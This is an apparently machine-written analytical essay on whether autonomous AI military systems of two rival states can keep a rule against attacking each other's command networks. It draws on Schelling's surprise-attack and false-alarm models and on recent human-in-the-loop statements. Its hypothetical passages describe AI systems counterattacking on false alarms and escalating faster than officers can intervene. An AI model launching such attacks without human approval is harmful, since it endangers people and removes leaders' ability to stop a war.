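# Mutual restraint between autonomous AI systems when one side prefers to strike first

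## The problem: a shared rule and a rival who would rather strike first

Mutual restraint is an arrangement in which opponents each refrain from certain attacks as long as the other does the same. It is harder to maintain when both sides leave much of the fighting to autonomous AI systems, which choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. It is harder still when one side would rather strike first than trust the other to hold back. Cold War strategists faced this problem with nuclear weapons, when American ideas about agreed limits in a nuclear war conflicted with a Soviet doctrine that favoured pre-emption.

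Treaties currently offer little help. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended with no agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists both failures, though it suggests that states might agree more easily on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear questions. In November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said the declaration would force nobody to comply. A rule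 between autonomous systems would therefore have to depend mainly on each side's interest in keeping it.

### Two states and one rule

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, are not yet at war. Each has an AI system that runs its cyber operations and directs its drones. People set the aims, and the systems choose when and how to pursue them. Both governments have instructed their systems not to attack the other state's command network. This network consists of the headquarters, computers and communication links that leaders use to learn what is happening and send orders. A would like to rely on this shared rule, but B may prefer to strike first.

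Both have good reasons to want the rule. A government that has lost its network cannot order its forces to stop and may not receive a truce offer. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that American doctrine requires nuclear command and control to be survivable and enduring because the president must be able to direct nuclear forces throughout a crisis. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) add that an attack could be misread, in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on new military technologies. Many satellites and communication networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so B could mistake an attack meant to blind its drones for the start of one on its nuclear weapons. Yet the network is also a tempting target, because an enemy that cannot send orders may be unable to hit back.

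Experts are already discussing a similar rule. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals on AI and nuclear command systems that two members of a US–China expert dialogue published in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed an explicit ban on AI attacking such systems autonomously. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. They are also narrower than the rule between A and B in that neither would prohibit an attack ordered by a human.

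### Basic terms

A *restraint rule* is a limit on targets, weapons or timing that each side observes on the understanding that the other does too. The ban on attacking command networks limits targets. A and B could also limit weapons by agreeing not to use a certain type of malware, or limit timing by agreeing to wait an hour before responding to an intrusion. If B spares A's network only because it wants to keep eavesdropping on it, B is not following a restraint rule, and A should not expect B to hold back once it no longer wants to eavesdrop.

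An attack is *pre-emptive* when the attacker believes that the other side is about to attack. For example, B sees A's drones being fueled and strikes that night. An attack is *preventive* when the attacker expects the other side to be stronger or more dangerous later. For example, A plans no attack but will have a much better AI system next year, so B strikes now. Proof that A's drones are only on exercise would remove B's reason for the pre-emptive attack, but not its reason for the preventive one. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses both for the same pressure within a paragraph.

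AI may strengthen the preventive motive in particular. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, notes that China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700, but argues that leaders seem to regard a comparable deficit in AI as total defeat. It adds that they fear a rival who pulls ahead may stay ahead for good. A state with that fear has a reason to act early, whether or not the fear is well founded.

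*Counterforce* means attacks on the other side's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. The rule between A and B forbids one type of counterforce attack and does not cover the others. Such attacks can favor the side that moves first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, with five warheads on each missile, and two warheads aimed at a silo have a 95 percent chance of destroying the missile inside. The side that moves first fires 40 missiles, which carry 200 warheads, two for every enemy silo. About five enemy missiles survive, and the attacker still has 60. If it had waited, it might have been the side left with five. The *first-strike advantage* is the gain from attacking first compared with being attacked first. In this example it is large, even though the two sides started with identical arsenals.

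The belief that striking first brings an advantage can do as much harm when it is false as when it is true. Before the First World War, governments thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, when in fact they favoured the defence. An AI Frontiers commentary lists this belief among the causes of the rush to war in 1914. It describes a similar belief today, that AI rewards whoever strikes first in everything from air strikes to cyberattacks.

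The advantage disappears if the victim has a *secure second strike*, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable effect. If the victim in the missile example had a few armed submarines hidden at sea, the attacker's 60 remaining missiles would no longer protect its own cities. Retaliation also requires orders, which is why the command network matters so much to A and B. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter to address this problem. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, the system would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Specialists still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

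*Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. Suppose that B fears an attack tonight. If its drones and network would survive, B can wait and see. Otherwise, B has a reason to strike first, and A, which can work this out too, has a reason to strike before B. Even under crisis stability, war can still come if one side deliberately chooses it, as Horowitz says of the broader idea of strategic stability.

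### What a preference for striking first can mean

To say that B "prefers pre-emption" can mean quite different things, and the prospects of the rule depend on which of them is true.

B may value winning more than peace. Such a *predatory* rival would attack even if it were certain that A never would, provided the attack was likely enough to succeed. (Strictly speaking, this is not pre-emption.) Promises and inspections that prove A's good faith do not change B's mind, and they may make matters worse by assuring B that its own network is safe while it prepares. The rule lasts only as long as breaking it would fail or would do B more harm than victory is worth. In describing a stable crisis, in which neither side feels pressure to pre-empt, Horowitz assumes that both sides want to avoid war, which is not true of a predatory B.

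A *fearful* rival ranks peace above even a successful surprise attack, but it would rather strike than be struck. Even though both states then want the rule to hold, it may collapse because each worries that the other is afraid enough to strike first. The American economist Thomas Schelling modeled how this happens. Reassurance helps a great deal, as does anything that would let B survive a betrayal, such as a backup network, because B could then keep the rule without being sure that A will. A has to be more careful with threats against this rival than against a predatory one, because drones that A puts on alert as a deterrent look much like preparations for the attack that B fears.

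B's doctrine, or the training of its AI system, may also make it strike on warning, whatever its interests. B's leaders may want peace and may even trust A, but their standing orders treat a certain pattern of signals as an incoming attack and require them to attack in response. Whether such a *doctrine-bound* rival strikes depends on what counts as a warning and on whether anyone can overrule the warning. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. A system built to act on the warning would have attacked regardless of his doubts. That would have been a first strike, though the people who wrote the orders would have considered it retaliation.

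A warning system that uses machine learning would have to be trained on simulated nuclear attacks, as Horowitz notes, because there is no large set of real ones. It may then misread real signals in ways that nobody has foreseen. Threats and assurances to B's leaders can help only before a warning comes in, if they persuade the leaders to rewrite the orders, retrain the system or require a human decision between the alarm and the attack. A can also avoid manoeuvres that B's system is likely to misread.

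A can find these rivals hard to tell apart, because each keeps drones ready and plants malware where it might be useful. The categories also overlap, since a doctrine of striking on warning usually began as somebody's fear or ambition and can outlast it. A still has to act on a guess. It invites an attack if it reassures a predatory rival, and it may provoke one if it threatens a fearful rival.

### How much militaries delegate to machines

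The example is close to present practice in cyber and drone warfare. According to AI Frontiers, American and Israeli forces used AI during the 2026 war with Iran to follow hundreds of thousands of moving parts, analyse possible targets and divide them up for thousands of strikes. American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran also used AI for tracking and targeting. This shows that machines now do much of the work before an attack, but not that they decided whom to attack without human approval. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September that the United States would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities.

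Governments treat the launch of nuclear weapons differently. Nuclear systems have included automation since the 1960s, but people still make the decision to launch. The American defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. AI Frontiers also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is good evidence about launch decisions but weaker evidence about the systems around them. Lora Saalman, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. Russia's position is less clear. Horowitz names France, China, Britain and the United States as the states that have promised to keep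 AI out of key nuclear decisions, and he notes that Putin spoke in 2018 of a nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle, whose existence remains disputed.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that it was a valuable first step but that much work remained. Donald Trump and Xi appear to have gone further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both sides had agreed to launch no major military operation "without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported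 in more general terms that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ found no details of their content or timing (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

These statements leave key terms undefined. The phrase "human in the loop" does not specify how much control the human must have, and Su and Chernavskikh (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, call for discussion of the precise level. Jiang wants a shared definition because two governments could use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. A quiet intrusion into B's command network might not count as a "major military operation", and if it did, an officer's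 ten-second approval of a machine's plan would arguably count as human involvement.

Specialists also disagree on whether AI makes first strikes more likely overall. Trinkunas and Lin are pessimistic for the short to medium term. They fear that AI surveillance, together with drone swarms and very fast munitions, could expose mobile missiles and even submarines, and that states would respond by preparing to launch on warning or by giving field commanders advance authority to fire. They concede that defenders may fool the sensors or corrupt the data used to train an attacker's AI, so the attacker can never be sure of finding everything. Horowitz thinks there are logical arguments on both sides and no evidence yet to decide between them. He points out that finding a mobile launcher is not enough, since it may move before the weapon arrives, and that faster detection of a launch could give leaders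 more time to think. Militaries also want weapons that work and that they control. He thinks the deciding factor is a state's confidence in its second strike, because a more confident state sees less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. If he is right, the riskiest automation will tend to appear in states that already fear a first strike.

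## How fear of attack can defeat a rule that both sides want

A restraint rule can fail between two rivals, A and B, that fear attack from each other, even if both prefer peace to a successful surprise attack. A must consider whether B might attack, and whether B might do so only because it expects A to attack.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, compared the fear of being attacked first to meeting an armed burglar. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the man is about to shoot, or that the man thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and each further guess seems to add a reason to fire. The paper, reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war like this.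 Schelling concluded that they could not if they simply chose whether to attack, but could if they relied on a fallible warning system.

### The payoffs and the limit

Schelling first tried to list the fears separately: the chance that B really prefers to attack, the chance that B thinks A does, the chance that B thinks A thinks B does, and so on. He gave this up because each chance had to be guessed and could not be derived from the one before. Instead he gave each side a single number, P, the chance that it attacks although it should not. P can cover an irrational leader, an accidental launch, or a government whose real preferences differ from what everybody assumes. For A and B, it would also cover an AI system that mistakes harmless network traffic for an intrusion and hits back. Both sides know both values of P.

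Peace is worth 1 to each side. A side that attacks by surprise gets h, and its victim gets minus h. If both attack at once, each gets 0, which stands for an even chance of winning or losing. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −h, h |
| **A attacks** | h, −h | 0, 0 |

If B is sure to attack, A does better to attack as well, because it gets 0 instead of minus h. This gain of h is A's *pre-emptive incentive*. If B is sure to stay peaceful, an attack brings A h instead of 1. The difference, h − 1, is A's *predatory incentive*, and it is negative as long as h is below 1. A does not know which case it is in, only that B attacks with probability P. It should hold back if what it risks by waiting is smaller than what it would throw away by attacking:

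P × h < (1 − P) × (1 − h)

This simplifies to **P < 1 − h**. If h is 0.5, restraint is better for A as long as the chance that B attacks is below 50 percent. If h is 0.9, the limit is 10 percent. A's own chance of attacking by mistake makes peace worth less to both sides but does not change which choice is better for A.

The limit is this generous partly because Schelling set the victim's loss equal to the attacker's gain. His general formula compares the loss from attacking wrongly with the loss from wrongly failing to attack, and the second could be much larger. If the loss of its command network counted as 5 for A instead of 0.5, and h stayed at 0.5, A should attack once B's P passed about 9 percent. A state with no backup network might well judge its loss to be that large.

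### The jump from restraint to joint attack

Schelling found that if each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake and h is 0.5, the two sides' fear of each other does not raise that chance. This is counterintuitive, because A has to worry about B's mistakes and also about B's worry over A's mistakes. But holding back is worth 0.64 to each side, while attacking an opponent that means to hold back is worth only 0.4. Both sides can work this out, and each knows that the other can, so neither has a reason to attack in self-defence.

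At 80 percent each, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1. Each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, so both now attack and get 0, slightly less than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

One value above the limit is enough to cause this. Suppose B's P is 80 percent and A's is 20 percent. B would still prefer to hold back if A did. But A has good reason to attack, and B knows this, so B attacks too. B's unreliable AI system has caused a war that B's leaders did not want. Either both sides hold back, apart from the original mistakes, or both are certain to attack. With the limit at 50 percent, the rule survives a rise in P from 10 to 40 percent but not one from 49 to 51 percent.

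Schelling thought that below the limit the two sides could keep an informal agreement, because neither would gain by cheating. This would help A and B, since nobody is likely to enforce their rule. However, his conclusion depends on some demanding assumptions. If A is certain that B will attack, A should attack too, however small h is, so mutual attack is always a possible outcome. Schelling rules it out by assuming that two players will choose peace if both see that it is best for both. He concedes that this assumption is questionable when peace is only a little better than a successful attack.

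Both sides must also know the true values of P. Suppose the limit is 50 percent and B's P is only 10 percent, but A believes it is 60 percent. A will attack. If B finds out what A believes, B has to attack as well, even though A is wrong. Neither government is likely to know how often its own AI system would make mistakes in a real crisis, let alone its rival's. (Programs that could read each other's code might do better.)

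Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn, with some chance of a mistaken attack at every move. The small chances accumulate, so a 1 percent chance per move comes to just over 50 percent after 69 moves. If that is above the limit, whoever moves first attacks immediately. An AI system that reconsiders every second makes 69 moves in little more than a minute. In practice its errors from one second to the next would be closely related, so the total would not grow this fast. But a low error rate per decision can still add up to a high risk if the system makes a great many decisions, so A should consider the error rate over the whole crisis.

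### When a surprise attack may fail

So far we have assumed that a surprise attack on an opponent that holds back always succeeds. If it succeeds only with probability Q, the attacker gains Qh on average and the victim loses the same amount. If Q is the same for both sides, the condition for holding back becomes **P < 1 − Qh**. When h is 0.9, lowering Q from 1 to 0.5 raises the limit on P from 10 to 55 percent.

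Q matters even more against a predatory rival. Suppose h is 1.5, so that B prefers winning to peace. If success were certain, B would attack even an opponent it trusted completely. But if Q is 0.5, an attack is worth only 0.75, less than peace, and B will hold back as long as A's P is below 25 percent. So the rule can restrain a side that would break it if sure of winning. The margin is thin, though, and it disappears when Q reaches two thirds, because an attack is then worth as much as peace. B also acts on its own estimate of Q, so it will attack if its planners believe Q is 0.7 when it is actually 0.5.

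A can lower B's chance of success by protecting what B would attack. Schelling pointed out that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving. Backup links and spare headquarters would do the same for a command network.

A may even gain by reducing its *own* ability to surprise B. Suppose h is 0.5, B's P is 60 percent and A's is 20 percent. Attacking is worth 0.2 to A and holding back only 0.12, so A will attack. B knows this and attacks too, and both get 0. Now suppose that A could not surprise B. Attacking would then be worth nothing to A, while holding back would be worth 0.08, so A holds back. B no longer has a reason to pre-empt an attack by A. A's payoff rises from 0 to 0.08, and B's from 0 to 0.56.

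Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. Similarly, A might tell B about security holes in B's network that A's system could have exploited. But Schelling's argument requires B to see that A has lost the ability to surprise it. This is harder to show by disclosing security holes than by closing a bomber base, because B can check that the base is closed but cannot easily rule out that A has other holes in reserve.

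### Alarms that make each other worse

Schelling thought the spiral of fear could be real. If the man and the burglar shoot out of nervousness instead of calculation, each one's nerves make the other more nervous, and the chance of a shot keeps rising. A government that decides by committee could behave the same way if its members vote for an attack at different levels of danger, since each increase in danger then leads a few more of them to vote for it. But he wanted a version for a single rational player, and he found one in the problem of false alarms.

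Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, recounts that by October 1957 the commander of the American bomber force was putting up to a third of his aircraft on fifteen-minute alert so that they could escape an attack on their bases. The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter had already seen that crews who respond to ambiguous evidence will respond to false alarms, and that if they ignore false alarms they may also ignore a real attack. His solution was to have the bombers fly to a fixed point and continue only if they received a special order. When the force's commander explained this procedure in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviet Union, unsure what the flights meant, might launch an attack of its own. The same month, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described a scenario in which two bomber fleets meet over the Arctic and each concludes from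 the sight of the other that the war has begun.

In Schelling's model, a warning system can mistake an incoming bomber for a seagull, which lets the attack succeed, or mistake a seagull for a bomber, which sets off an attack on an innocent opponent. Spending more on the system can reduce both kinds of error, but for a given system, a lower alarm threshold means fewer missed attacks and more false alarms. Each side sets its threshold to minimize its expected losses. If A thinks an attack has become more likely, it lowers its threshold, which makes A more likely to attack by mistake. B then faces a greater danger and usually lowers its own threshold too, so the chance of war rises even though neither side has decided to start one.

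The risk of attack depends heavily on how strongly each side reacts to danger from the other. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each side has a 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake when it has nothing to fear, and that each percentage point in the other side's chance of attacking adds half a point to its own. Each side's chance then rises from 2 percent to 3, then to 3.5, and settles at 4, which is 2 / (1 − 0.5). If each point adds 0.9 points instead, the chance climbs to 20 percent, which is 2 / (1 − 0.9). If each point adds a full point or more, the chance keeps growing until something else stops it.

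Combined with the earlier model, this means the rule can fail even when both sides start well inside the limit. If the limit is 10 percent and each side starts at 2 percent, a response of 0.5 leaves the rule intact, but a response of 0.9 takes both sides past the limit after six rounds of adjustment. The main fault of my straight-line simplification is that the response doesn't become steeper as the danger approaches the limit, as it does in Schelling's own equations.

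The two sides need not respond equally strongly. Under Schelling's test, the process settles if the *product* of the two responses is below 1, so a weak response from one side can offset a strong response from the other. Suppose B adds 1.5 points for every point of danger from A, while A adds only 0.5 for every point from B. The product is 0.75, and the chances settle at 12 percent for A and 20 percent for B. If A cuts its response to 0.1, they settle at about 2.6 and 5.9 percent, so A has made B much less dangerous without any agreement. However, A will now miss more real attacks, which it can withstand more easily if it has a backup network.

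A more sensitive system also catches more attacks, which lowers the other side's Q. When h is below 1 and the two sides are alike, Schelling found that both would do best with no false alarms at all, even if this meant having no warning system. When h is above 1, having no warning system no longer works, because each side would attack an opponent that could not see it coming. When h is 1.5, each system has to catch more than a third of attacks to make peace the better choice. So A can be slow to react to a fearful rival, but it has to accept some false alarms to detect attacks by a predatory one.

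Two fearful sides have a reason to negotiate higher thresholds, since both would gain from them. But a threshold consists largely of instructions about how long to wait and how sure to be, which the other side cannot observe. If one side cheats, the other may find out only when the war starts. Schelling therefore suggested that the two sides work on things they could both observe, such as forces poorly suited to surprise attack, or better warning systems for both, with the richer side paying for the poorer one's. However, some technical improvements would lead the two sides to accept more false alarms than before.

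Wilson gives a reason for caution about the whole model. Schelling, who had trained as a macroeconomist, borrowed its mathematics from Keynesian models in which national income and spending adjust to each other. He also took the assumption that each side treats the other's behaviour as fixed, which came from a classic model of two competing firms. Wilson argues that stability was never inherent in the logic of nuclear deterrence, and that Wohlstetter and others attached the idea to policies they already favoured. This does not make the spiral less possible, but only evidence about two real opponents can show whether they respond at a rate of 0.5 or 1.5.

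### Automated detection and response

The model fits automated defences well, although Schelling had radar and bombers in mind. Suppose A's AI system scores all activity on its network from 0 to 100 and counterattacks B's network when the score passes 90. As tension rises, A's operators lower the threshold to 80. A few of the resulting counterattacks are mistakes. B's system records them as unprovoked attacks, and B lowers its threshold in turn.

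The assumption that each side takes the other's behaviour as given may fit such systems better than it fit Cold War governments. Unlike a good diplomat, a system that only retunes itself on last week's data would not consider how B will react to A's new threshold. Designers could train it to anticipate B's reaction, but they would need realistic examples of how B behaves in a crisis. Such examples are scarce, as are the real nuclear attacks that would be needed to train a warning system.

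If the responses stay the same, faster adjustment does not change where the process settles, but it gives people less time to notice the process and stop it. Wohlstetter's bombers could turn round at a fixed point if no order to continue came, whereas two AI systems could complete six rounds of adjustment before an officer had read the first alert.

What the system does after an alarm probably matters more than how quickly it acts. If A's system disconnects part of A's network and switches to a backup, a false alarm inconveniences A and gives B nothing to fear. If it attacks, the false alarm leads to a real attack, which B's system will correctly identify. Some responses are ambiguous. Probing B's network to find the source of an intrusion may be purely defensive, but B could read it as the first stage of an attack, much as Dulles feared that the Soviet Union would misread the bomber flights.

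A can therefore use a low threshold for protecting itself and a much higher one, or a human decision, for attacking B. In Schelling's model a single threshold governs both, so catching more attacks always means launching more mistaken ones. Separating the thresholds weakens this link but cannot remove it if A's protective measures are poor, because a state that expects that within minutes it will no longer be able to respond will still want to respond at the first sign of trouble.

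Schelling observed that two sides have less reason to relax their alerts if either must also guard against somebody else. He compared them to two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building, each of whom might take the other for a burglar. He also mentioned work by Arthur Lee Burns of the Australian National University on a third party that provokes a war between two others through an act whose author is unclear. Network intrusions suit this purpose because it is often hard to tell who is behind them. If C breaks into A's command network and makes it look like B's work, A's system may correctly detect the attack but blame B and retaliate.

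### How often states have attacked out of fear

The political scientist Dan Reiter concluded in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. This suggests that mutual fear is less dangerous than the burglar story implies. According to the Carnegie Council, he counted only three such wars in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Scholars have questioned whether even the 1967 war was pre-emptive.

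*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) found a much higher figure, but for a broader category. Lindley classed between 19 and 33 percent of 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 as pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 percent. He generally counted a war when a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. His data did not record how imminent the threat was, so he could not separate pre-emptive wars from preventive ones. The two findings are compatible if most of Lindley's cases were preventive, and the Carnegie Council describes preventive wars as common.

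Pre-emptive war may be rare because war usually costs more than the advantage of striking first is worth. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains this as a bargaining problem. Suppose two equally strong sides dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, each can expect 45 from a surprise attack after costs, so both would prefer an even split. If it raises the chance to 65 percent, each expects 55, and no division of the territory can satisfy both. Advantages that large are uncommon, but smaller ones still narrow the range of acceptable deals, so they can contribute to wars that aren't usually called pre-emptive.

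Leaders are also seldom sure that an attack is coming. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, points out that even conspicuous preparations may be a feint or a defensive measure, and that telling which usually requires closely held information about the other side's intentions. Striking first also does diplomatic harm, which military planners tend to overlook. But the study warns that a state convinced that the United States is about to overthrow its government may still strike first, and threats of retaliation are unlikely to deter it because it has little left to lose.

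All this fits Schelling's first model reasonably well. If war is so destructive that even a successful surprise attack is worth only 0.1, a state should hold back unless it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 90 percent. States that expect to deal with each other for decades also have more to lose than the model allows, since it covers only a single encounter. The count of wars is much weaker evidence about the warning-system model, because it leaves out false alarms that somebody caught in time, such as the one Petrov reported as a malfunction in 1983, and would leave out a spiral of alerts that stopped short of war. The three cases also include the First World War, so even a small number can do a great deal of harm.

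The reasons for past restraint may be weaker between A and B. An attack on a computer network can seem to carry little risk for the side that launches it, at least at first, and the attacker has less reason to fear diplomatic consequences if it expects to stay hidden. Leaders who doubted their intelligence reports could wait another day for better information, but an automated system with a fixed threshold attacks as soon as the score is high enough, unless its designers have built in a reason to wait.

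## What retaliation and the value of continued peace can hold

Unlike Schelling's two sides, who meet only once, A and B expect to face each other for decades, so whichever of them attacks also gives up years of peace. The usual argument for restraint between lasting rivals relies on this loss. If A breaks the rule, B stops keeping it too, which game theorists call a grim trigger strategy, and both live with the conflict from then on. Suppose peace is worth 1 a year to each side, and each values the coming year at 90 percent of the present one. Lasting peace is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10. If the gains from a surprise attack, less the harm from B's retaliation, come to 8, A should keep the rule. A government that fears a coup might value next year at only 80 percent of this one, which cuts the value of lasting peace to 5.

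The argument weakens when a single attack can end the relationship, because a defeated victim cannot retaliate. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model a war that permanently eliminates the loser. The winner takes the loser's territory and no longer has to pay for an army against it. Giving more weight to the future then no longer favours peace. If peace is worth 1 a year to B, victory 1.5 a year and defeat nothing, B gains on average by attacking whenever its chance of winning exceeds two thirds. This threshold is the same whether B looks one year ahead or fifty, because a longer horizon raises the values of victory and peace in the same proportion.

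In Bressler and colleagues' model, the outcome changes from certain peace to certain war as the advantage moves from the defender to the attacker. Heavy arms spending can add to the temptation to attack, since it makes peace less valuable. However, the researchers warn that governments have often overestimated the attacker's advantage. Austria-Hungary expected a quick victory over Serbia in 1914, as Iraq did over Iran in 1980, but both fought for years in wars of attrition.

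### Temptation and fear

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) separates two reasons for attacking a long-term rival. In each period, two sides, A and B, choose between peace and attack. Any attack ends the peace for good, and each side then receives a fixed payoff that covers the whole war, including any retaliation. The table shows A's payoffs, with invented numbers in brackets; B's are the same.

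| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | V (10) | S (−3) |
| **A attacks** | F (8) | W (2) |

V is the present value of peace if both sides keep holding back. F is A's payoff from a surprise attack, S is its payoff if B surprises it, and W is its payoff if both attack at once. Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that F > W > S, so moving first always has some advantage.

A's predatory incentive here is F − V, or −2, so A would be worse off if it attacked a peaceful B. A's pre-emptive incentive is W − S, or 5.

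If both sides know what peace is worth, and each knows that the other knows, peace can last as long as **F ≤ V** for both. This condition tests only for predation, so W and S do not matter: two sides that both expect peace have no surprise attack to fear. Mutual attack remains possible, as in Schelling's model. A and B meet the condition, since F is 8 and V is 10.

The result changes if each side reads the situation slightly differently. Suppose each estimates the value of peace with a small random error and holds back only if its estimate is above some cutoff. If A's estimate falls exactly at the cutoff, B's is as likely to be below it as above it, so A faces an even chance that B will attack. Holding back is then worth (V + S) / 2 to A and attacking is worth (F + W) / 2. Restraint is better only if

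**F − V + W − S < 0**

This test covers fear as well as predation, because the pre-emptive incentive now counts as much as the predatory one. The example fails the test because the two incentives add up to 3 (−2 + 5). If the other side is equally likely to attack or hold back, holding back is worth 3.5 and attacking is worth 5. Both sides therefore attack, although each would prefer lasting peace even to a successful surprise attack.

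Better intelligence does not solve this. Smaller errors make it rarer for A and B to fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, but when A's estimate is at the cutoff, it still faces even odds that B will attack. If B thought peace nearly worthless, it would attack no matter what it expected A to do. If A's estimate of the value of peace is only slightly higher, A attacks as a precaution because B might be in that position. At a slightly higher estimate still, B attacks because A might be taking that precaution, and so on. This stops only where peace is valuable enough to justify holding back despite even odds of being attacked.

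The fear test is much stricter than Schelling's threshold when mistakes are rare. With his payoffs, it allows restraint only if h is below 0.5, whereas his two sides could hold back at an h of 0.9 if each had less than a 10 percent chance of attacking by mistake. The results differ because Schelling's players know all the numbers and trust each other to choose the better outcome.

### Accommodating a fearful rival

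A and B can restore peace by protecting their networks. If backup links raise S from −3 to 1 for both sides, the pre-emptive incentive falls from 5 to 1, and the sum becomes −1. Any S above 0 would be enough. If the other payoffs stayed the same, A and B could also raise V above 13, for example through trade that a war would cut off, or reduce F below 5 through harsher retaliation.

| | F − V | W − S | Sum | Result |
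|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful rivals, exposed networks | −2 | 5 | 3 | Both attack |
| Fearful rivals, backup networks | −2 | 1 | −1 | Peace can last |
| Predatory rivals (F is 12), backup networks | 2 | 1 | 3 | Both attack |

Protection helps against a predatory rival only if it lowers F. Such a rival's F exceeds its V, so it attacks even if it is reassured that A will hold back. It also attacks if it expects A to attack, because W is better than S.

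A has to make B's attack less profitable or peace more valuable to B, and even this may not be enough. Suppose A's threats cut F from 12 to 9, which is less than V. B would now prefer peace, but if the networks are exposed, the pre-emptive incentive of 5 is still much larger than the margin of 1. B's motive for attacking is now fear of being attacked rather than gain, and A has to deal with that fear.

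Protection can also backfire. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, point out that a shield against surprise attack also protects its owner from retaliation if it attacks first. Suppose a backup network makes every year of war 0.1 better for A. If A values next year at 90 percent of this one, the network adds 0.9 to A's F. At 99 percent, it adds 9.9. The network reduces A's pre-emptive incentive only by the extra help it gives in the first year of a surprise attack, which is the same in both cases. A shield on one side therefore tends to destabilize peace when both sides are patient, unless it helps the victim of a surprise attack far more than it helps a state that was ready for war.

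A defensive alliance avoids this problem if the ally fights only when its partner is attacked first. This helps the victim and hurts the aggressor, so the partner has less to fear from waiting and gains no protection if it attacks first. But the ally must be able to tell who started the war. If it cannot, Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that the alliance works like a shield and may be destabilizing. Allies of A and B could easily be unable to tell, since it is often unclear who is behind an intrusion.

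### Unequal sides and larger arsenals

When the two sides have different payoffs, the fear test becomes a comparison of products:

(V − F for A) × (V − F for B) > (W − S for A) × (W − S for B)

Both terms on the left must be positive, so the rule fails if either side is predatory. The terms on the right multiply because each side's fear reinforces the other's. If B has a strong reason to pre-empt, A has more reason to expect an attack, which makes A's own reason to pre-empt matter more.

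In the original example, the left side is 2 × 2 and the right is 5 × 5, so peace fails by 4 to 25. If only A protects its network and its pre-emptive incentive falls to 1, the right side is 5, which is still slightly too high. If A's incentive falls to 0.5, the right side is 2.5 and peace can last, although B's network is as exposed as before. B can afford to wait because A has so little reason to rush. (This assumes A's protection leaves its own F unchanged, which the problem with shields makes doubtful.)

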